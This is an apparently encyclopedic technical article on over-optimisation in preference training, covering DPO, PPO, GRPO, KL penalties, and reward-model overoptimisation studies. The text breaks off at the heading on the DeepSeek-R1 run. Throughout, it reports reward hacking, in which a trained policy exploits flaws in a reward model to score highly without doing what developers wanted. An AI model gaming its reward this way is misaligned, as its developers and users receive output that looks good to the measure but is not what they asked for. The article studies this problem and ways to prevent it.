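# Over-optimisation in preference training of reasoning models, and the KL-regularised updates meant to prevent it

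## Preference training, reasoning models and the KL penalty

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. A person who could not write the ideal answer can often still pick the better of two. Developers first used the method widely on chat assistants and now also apply it to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the reasoning trace) before they give a final answer.

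Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. A preference judgement only compares responses, so it doesn't provide the numerical reward that reinforcement learning needs.

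### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark can come from a human annotator or from another language model. To turn such marks into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

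P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) describes the model as a local approximation that leaves out tired raters, ambiguous cases and real disagreement about values. The model is attractive because it yields a simple loss, the quantity that training reduces.

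A reward model is a network that learns to supply r. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to lower the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, and you can't tell from a raw score alone whether a response is good.

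The preference pairs also constrain the reward model's scores only for the kinds of response they contain. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out an important qualification. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher in general, and a policy trained hard against it will then pad its answers.

### The KL penalty and its exact solution

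The usual precaution is to raise the reward while staying close to a model that already writes sensibly. This is the reference model, generally the policy's own starting point. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the roles of the two models in the example gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It grows fastest when the policy gives high probability to a response the reference model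 almost never produces. If the reference model had given A a probability of 0.001, the divergence for the same policy would be 5.9 nats.

The KL-regularised objective subtracts this divergence from the reward:

maximise: expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the distribution it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

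The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Take one prompt and drop x from the notation. Written out, the objective is

Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

Because r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π_opt(y) be the denominator divided by Z. The objective then becomes

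β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π_opt. With the prompt restored:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then renormalises. If A in the example has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the optimal policy chooses A 73% of the time with β = 1, 90% of the time with β = 0.455 (the policy used above), and almost always with β = 0.1. The exponential also applies to errors in the reward, so a low β is safe only to the extent that the reward is right. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against any correctly scored response by about 22,000.

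### Direct preference optimisation

Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute π_opt directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and in that difference the two β · log Z(x) terms cancel:

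P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( β · log( π_opt(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π_opt(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

This expresses the probability of a human judgement through two language models and no reward model. The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of the unknown π_opt and fits it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

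DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response, and their difference is the margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the margin becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The margin measures only change relative to the reference model, so it starts at zero even for a pair on which the reference model already favoured the chosen response.

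Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using non-reasoning models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found it at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaced.

### PPO, GRPO and where the responses come from

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), keeps the separate reward model and searches for the optimal policy by trial. Its standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates a batch of responses, and PPO estimates an advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network typically about as large as the policy. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Without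 a limit, this would produce what *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) calls an "excessively large policy update", so PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With a clip range of 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation that takes little compute to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for an update to be reliable. The KL penalty is separate from clipping, and in PPO it is usually subtracted from the reward at each token.

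Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the basic version every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), argues that value models are especially hard to train for long traces, because the policy may revise or contradict itself midway, which makes the final reward very hard to predict from a partial response. The same report compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, a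 set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter coding model. PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning, so the case for GRPO is largely that it needs less compute and less tuning.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, which means they train on responses freshly sampled from the current policy. DPO in its original form is offline and trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, but the pairs become less representative of the policy's responses as the policy changes. Online training scores the policy's current responses, but these may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. DPO can also be used with fresh data if a developer samples new pairs from the current policy and has them judged.

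### How developers train a reasoning model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, write a reasoning model as a policy in two parts, one for the trace and one for the answer given the trace:

π(trace, answer | x) = π(trace | x) · π(answer | x, trace)

Training starts from a base model that has learned only to predict text. The model first learns to reproduce written-out reasoning traces through supervised fine-tuning. It then goes through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, followed by preference training for helpfulness and safety. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) writes that the model learns form from supervised traces, judgement from a program's checks on its answers, and taste from preferences.

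DeepSeek-R1 went through a version of this sequence. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example traces, then ran reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could compute, chiefly for correct answers. After another supervised round that mixed reasoning with other material, they ran a second reinforcement-learning phase of 1,700 steps, using preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Most of the reasoning ability came from training on checkable answers. A sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no supervised traces or preference training, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

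Developers disagree about when to do preference training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model that ends with RLHF. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this order worked better than skipping DPO. Further supervised training on the chosen responses alone made the Olmo model worse on every evaluation, so the benefit of DPO came from the contrast with the rejected responses.

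The checkable stage doesn't need a learned judge because a program can compare a final number with the answer key or run code against tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts of this kind, so its developers didn't have to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. The method has limits even within mathematics. The DeepSeek team left proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Open-ended requests are even harder to check. No program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful, for example. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that such requests often have neither a unique path to a solution nor intermediate steps that anyone could verify.

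People can judge responses, but not fast enough for this kind of training. DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement-learning phase used 512 responses per step. At that rate, 400 steps produce about 200,000 responses, each of which needs a score before training can continue, so a reward model supplies the scores instead. For helpfulness, the DeepSeek team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The labels came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people, so the reward model learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. The team trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer,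 while the safety model also scored the reasoning trace.

Developers are somewhat wary of such judges. The DeepSeek team declined to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Chang and colleagues order their training stages largely by how easily a policy could game each reward, so RLHF comes last. They keep it because it works, raising their model's win rate from 38.6% to 53.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark.

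The KL penalty follows a similar logic, since a policy can move far from its starting point without harm if the reward is still correct there. *DeepSeekMath* presents the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model, but many developers loosen or drop it when a program checks the answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think ran with no KL penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

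### Over-optimisation, instability and gradient inefficiency

In over-optimisation, the proxy reward, the score being optimised, keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This can happen even when every training step does what its designers intended. Because the proxy reward keeps rising, the problem can't be detected from the training curve alone, so researchers check for it with a gold reward, a separate score that they trust more and do not train on. Reward hacking is the blatant case, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the reward to score highly without doing what was wanted. The DeepSeek team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

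Training becomes unstable when an update moves the policy too far or in a bad direction and damages it, sometimes so badly that the proxy reward falls too. Even a perfect reward would not prevent this. The DeepSeek team reports that setting the clip range too low cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while setting it too high can make training unstable. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters computed from a piece of data.) Long reasoning traces also make the gradient noisy because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the probability of a sampled trace varies enormously from one sample to the next. A KL penalty can also help with instability by discouraging large moves, but it does not remove the noise.

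Gradient inefficiency wastes computation but doesn't harm the policy. If all 16 responses in a GRPO group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and Chang and colleagues remove prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves. DPO has a milder version of the same problem, because the gradient from a pair shrinks as its margin grows. At a margin of 5, the pair's weight in the update is about 0.007, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, yet the computer still has to process both responses in full, including reasoning traces that can be thousands of tokens long.

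## How a policy over-optimises a reward model, and what a KL penalty can prevent

When the reward model overrates a bad response, over-optimisation can follow directly from the formula for the optimal policy, as an example with three responses shows.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is bland, B is good, and C is confident but wrong. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a proxy reward of 1.2, perhaps because the annotators liked confident prose.

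The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β) and renormalises. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3 · e¹ = 0.815 for B and 0.1 · e^1.2 = 0.332 for C. They sum to 1.747, so the probabilities are 0.343, 0.467 and 0.190. Training raises the expected true reward from 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20 to 0.467 − 0.190 = 0.28.

At β = 0.2 the same calculation gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 · e⁵ = 44.5 and 0.1 · e⁶ = 40.3. The policy now almost never produces response A and produces B and C about equally often, so expected true reward is 0.521 − 0.472 = 0.05. At β = 0.05 the exponentials are e²⁰ and e²⁴, which makes C 18 times as likely as B and lowers expected true reward to 0.052 − 0.948 = −0.90.

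| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.04 | 1.19 | −0.90 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. True reward peaks at about 0.29, near β = 0.6, and turns negative below β = 0.18, where C overtakes B.

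The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether or not the move improves the true reward. At β = 0.2, the policy is 0.99 nats from the reference model and gets a true reward of 0.05. Another policy at the same distance could get 0.95 by moving probability almost entirely onto B. The penalty is the same for both because it depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

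True reward rises and then falls as β decreases because its derivative with respect to 1/β equals the covariance of proxy reward and true reward under the current policy. At the start this covariance is positive (0.096), because optimising the proxy mainly replaces A with something better. Once A has little probability left, further optimisation mainly shifts probability between B and C, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The covariance is then negative, so true reward falls.

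The initial rise in true reward isn't guaranteed either. If C had a true reward of −3, the covariance would be negative from the start and true reward would fall immediately. Wahi (2026) makes the more general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the starting policy doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is, because an exploitable error may lie close to the starting point.

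### The measured curve

The true reward of a real response is unknown, and paying people to judge every intermediate policy would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model. The policy answered general instructions and wrote no reasoning trace.

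Gao and colleagues optimised the policy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the returned responses follow a new distribution. Gao and colleagues calculated its KL divergence from the original as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

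With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The initial policy scores zero by definition. The coefficients a and b differ by method and reward model. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance, and b is how fast that gain shrinks as distance grows.

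Setting the derivative to zero shows that gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b · exp(a/b − 1), and gold reward returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at values up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting known data.

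Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, a barely changed with the size of the reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small fall in b moves the peak a long way, because the KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with a/b. For example, with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at 20 nats with a height of 1.8. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises its height to 3.1.

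More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Gao and colleagues tested only those two policy sizes.

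"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimisation within one method, but a poor way to compare methods. A small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal, and a policy can also move far in directions that affect neither the reward model's score nor the true reward.

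### What the penalty did to gold reward

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but its gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. In their setup, the penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

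Other experiments suggest that a penalty can do somewhat more. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 chat models on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, using a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. They used the win rate during training to decide when to stop each run early. As judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% of the time with a tuned one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 21.7% and 27.6%.

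One possible reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping already slows the policy's movement, while Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. However, when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarisation task, no fixed value of β matched the gold reward they obtained by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy.

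Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested SignCert-PO, a method for choosing the direction in which the policy moves as well as how far it moves. It targets responses whose advantage may have the wrong sign, because a wrong sign causes the update to make a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

The reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. A response's radius is the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign of its advantage. It equals the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's features and the average features of its group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the amount of error in the weights that the developer wants to guard against.

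Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The first lies 1 unit from the group's average features, so its radius is 0.5 and it keeps 80% of its advantage. The second lies 10 units away, so its radius is 0.05 and its multiplier is −1, and the update makes the response less likely instead of more likely. Because its features are so far from the average, a small error in the reward model's weights could account for its whole advantage.

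Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits some of its normalisation, using the same Pythia model and the same kind of summarisation task. The gold judge was a reward model with 8 billion parameters. With β = 0.01 for both methods, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% for the fine-tuned starting model to 21.0% with Dr.GRPO and 60.0% with SignCert-PO. Gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then fell. Even that peak was below SignCert-PO's final level, so perfect early stopping would not have closed the gap.

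SignCert-PO still needed a strong enough KL penalty, though. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both methods. Its advantage also depended on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, SignCert-PO scored 66.0% and Dr.GRPO 66.9%, while a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The researchers chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold judge couldn't do.

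*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but the policy still maximises the same flawed proxy reward. The paper argues for correcting the reward instead.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Random noise in the reward model would not by itself produce the measured curve, in which gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds, on average, a fraction of a point of gold reward, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy. If gold reward and noise vary equally, each proxy point adds half a gold point.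 Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls. The fall must come from another kind of error, and Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimised responses are unlike those the reward model learned from.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked where on the quality scale errors do the most harm. They replaced each response's true reward by its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so that true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then supposed that the reward model reshuffles this scale through some function f, such that a response with true reward r receives proxy reward f(r), and that the proxy rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions the KL divergence of the optimal policy depends only on β and not on f. The win rate, which is the chance that the trained policy's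 response beats one from the reference model, is

win rate = ∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

Here u is a proxy reward, and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that received it. The factor exp(u/β) gives by far the most weight to values of u near 1, so the win rate depends mainly on the true rewards of the responses with the highest proxy rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared four cases: a correct reward model, one that reverses the whole order, one that reverses only the best responses, and one that reverses only the worst. Evaluating their formula, with half the responses reversed in each partial case, gives these win rates:

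| Error in the reward model | β = 0.2 (0.65 nats) | β = 0.1 (1.30 nats) | β = 0.02 (2.91 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Whole order reversed | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Misranking the worst half of responses barely lowers the policy's win rate. If the reward model misranks the best half instead, the win rate climbs from 0.50 to about 0.63 and then drops back towards 0.50, because the policy converges on a middling response that the reward model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly, and misgrades everything else, brings the policy close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

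The three-response example behaves the same way. Suppose the reward model had given C a proxy reward of 0.8 instead of 1.2. That is still far too high for a response whose true reward is −1, but it puts C below B. Expected true reward at β = 0.05 would then be 0.99 instead of −0.90.

The theory assumes that a response's proxy reward depends only on its true quality, so two equally good responses always receive the same score. This is a strong simplification, because real reward models' scores also depend on irrelevant features such as length.

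To test the idea in training, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then refined it by finding criteria that separated two sample responses. The samples came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) in one version and a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in another. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

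On medical questions, training with the initial rubrics led to a win rate of 21.7%. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good responses raised it to 22.4%, with one pair of excellent responses to 26.5%, and with four pairs of excellent responses from a range of models to 34.4%. On finance questions, the corresponding win rates were 37.2%, 39.1%, 42.2% and 49.6%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains until late in training.

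Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, the win rates partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined. The reward remained weak on high-quality responses, where accuracy matters most according to the theory. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the high-quality pairs, compared with about 70% of the low-quality ones. Part of the shortfall comes from ties, which the researchers counted as errors.

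### When the errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine an extreme version of errors at the top of the reward scale. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error that is occasionally enormous.

What a KL penalty can prevent depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning the probability that a response from the reference model scores above some high threshold t. A tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t increases, so that its product with exp(s · t) grows without limit for every positive s. Power laws such as 1/t³ have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

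Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference model, there are policies with as high an average proxy reward as one likes and as small a KL divergence as one likes. Their construction takes the responses scoring above t and raises their total probability to c/t for some constant c. Because each of them scores at least t, the average rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

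(c/t) · log( (c/t) / tail(t) )

Suppose c is 10 and the tail is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability of an extreme response from one in a billion to 1%. This increases the average proxy reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, a similar gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential, exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 nats for both values of t, so choosing rarer responses does not reduce it.

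If true quality has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only by a tiny amount, so the policy's responses are on average no better than the reference model's even as its proxy reward grows without bound. A limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out such policies, because their divergence is well below the limit. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary KL-penalised training, reward and divergence would more likely keep growing together.

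By contrast, they prove that true quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

To see whether reward is heavy-tailed in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random text. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward is always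 bounded, but the reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range a policy can reach, and that is the property that matters here.

So the heavy-tail condition probably did not hold for these two reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. That doesn't make a KL penalty sufficient, because the theorem in its favour also requires the reward model's errors to be independent of response quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet the highest proxy rewards all go to middling responses with large positive errors. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. The rubric experiments also suggest that light tails are not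 enough, since policies over-optimised a rubric reward even though it can't exceed 1 and so has no tail.

### Why a frozen reward model goes out of date

Developers usually train a reward model once and then leave it unchanged while the policy moves away from the kind of response the reward model learned from. On such unfamiliar responses, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, the score depends increasingly on superficial features that used to accompany quality. (DPO has no separate reward model to go out of date, but it over-optimises too.)

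In summarisation runs by Ono and colleagues, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%, which is chance, as Dr.GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point. Under SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed at around 60%. Distance alone does not explain the reward model's accuracy. In one of the Pythia runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model's loss on current summaries fell again once the reward had levelled off, even though training continued.

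The direct remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)). Adding the stages together gives

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The gain over a single reward model is b · d · log k, so retraining helps most when over-optimisation is severe (a large b) and the policy has to move a long way (a large d). This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Each stage also needs a new batch of preference judgements, which makes frequent retraining expensive.

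In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new judgements. R2M uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a response. The researchers found that hidden states from the policy's deeper layers were more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, which suggests that these states carry information about quality.

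R2M adds an attention module that combines the policy's hidden states for a response with the reward model's summary of it, and a final layer turns the result into a score. The score relies on the reward model's summary at first, and the hidden states gain weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M trains the module and the final layer with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as the chosen and rejected pair. A second loss term spreads out the scores within a group, because the responses become more alike during training. Most of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the overhead small.

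Huang and colleagues tested R2M on chat models, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. With GRPO, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 22.7% to 25.8% and that of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 29.5% to 35.6%. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate went from 75.2% to 81.0%.

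The hidden states seem to matter. In tests on the LLaMA model with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, the win rate was 28.4% with a frozen reward model and 34.5% with R2M. Retraining only the final layer on pairs that the reward model had labelled itself gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, which is worse than keeping the reward model frozen.

It is less clear that R2M prevents over-optimisation. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, but this was measured on a fixed set of test pairs, not on the policy's responses as it changed during training. Huang and colleagues report win rates at the end of training, which are not enough to tell whether gold reward would eventually fall. The policies trained with R2M also moved further from the reference model than those trained without it.

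R2M has a more basic problem in how it labels its pairs. It marks the response that the reward model currently scores highest as chosen, so a mistake in the highest scores becomes a training label. In the three-response example, R2M would mark the confident wrong answer as chosen and the bland one as rejected, unless the hidden states had already changed the ranking. Errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage, and these labels contain no outside information that could correct them.

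## Over-optimisation measured in reasoning models and reasoning judges

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in a policy that answered without a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-AI saw a similar divergence in a reasoning model while developing DeepSeek-R1.

### The DeepSeek-R1 run

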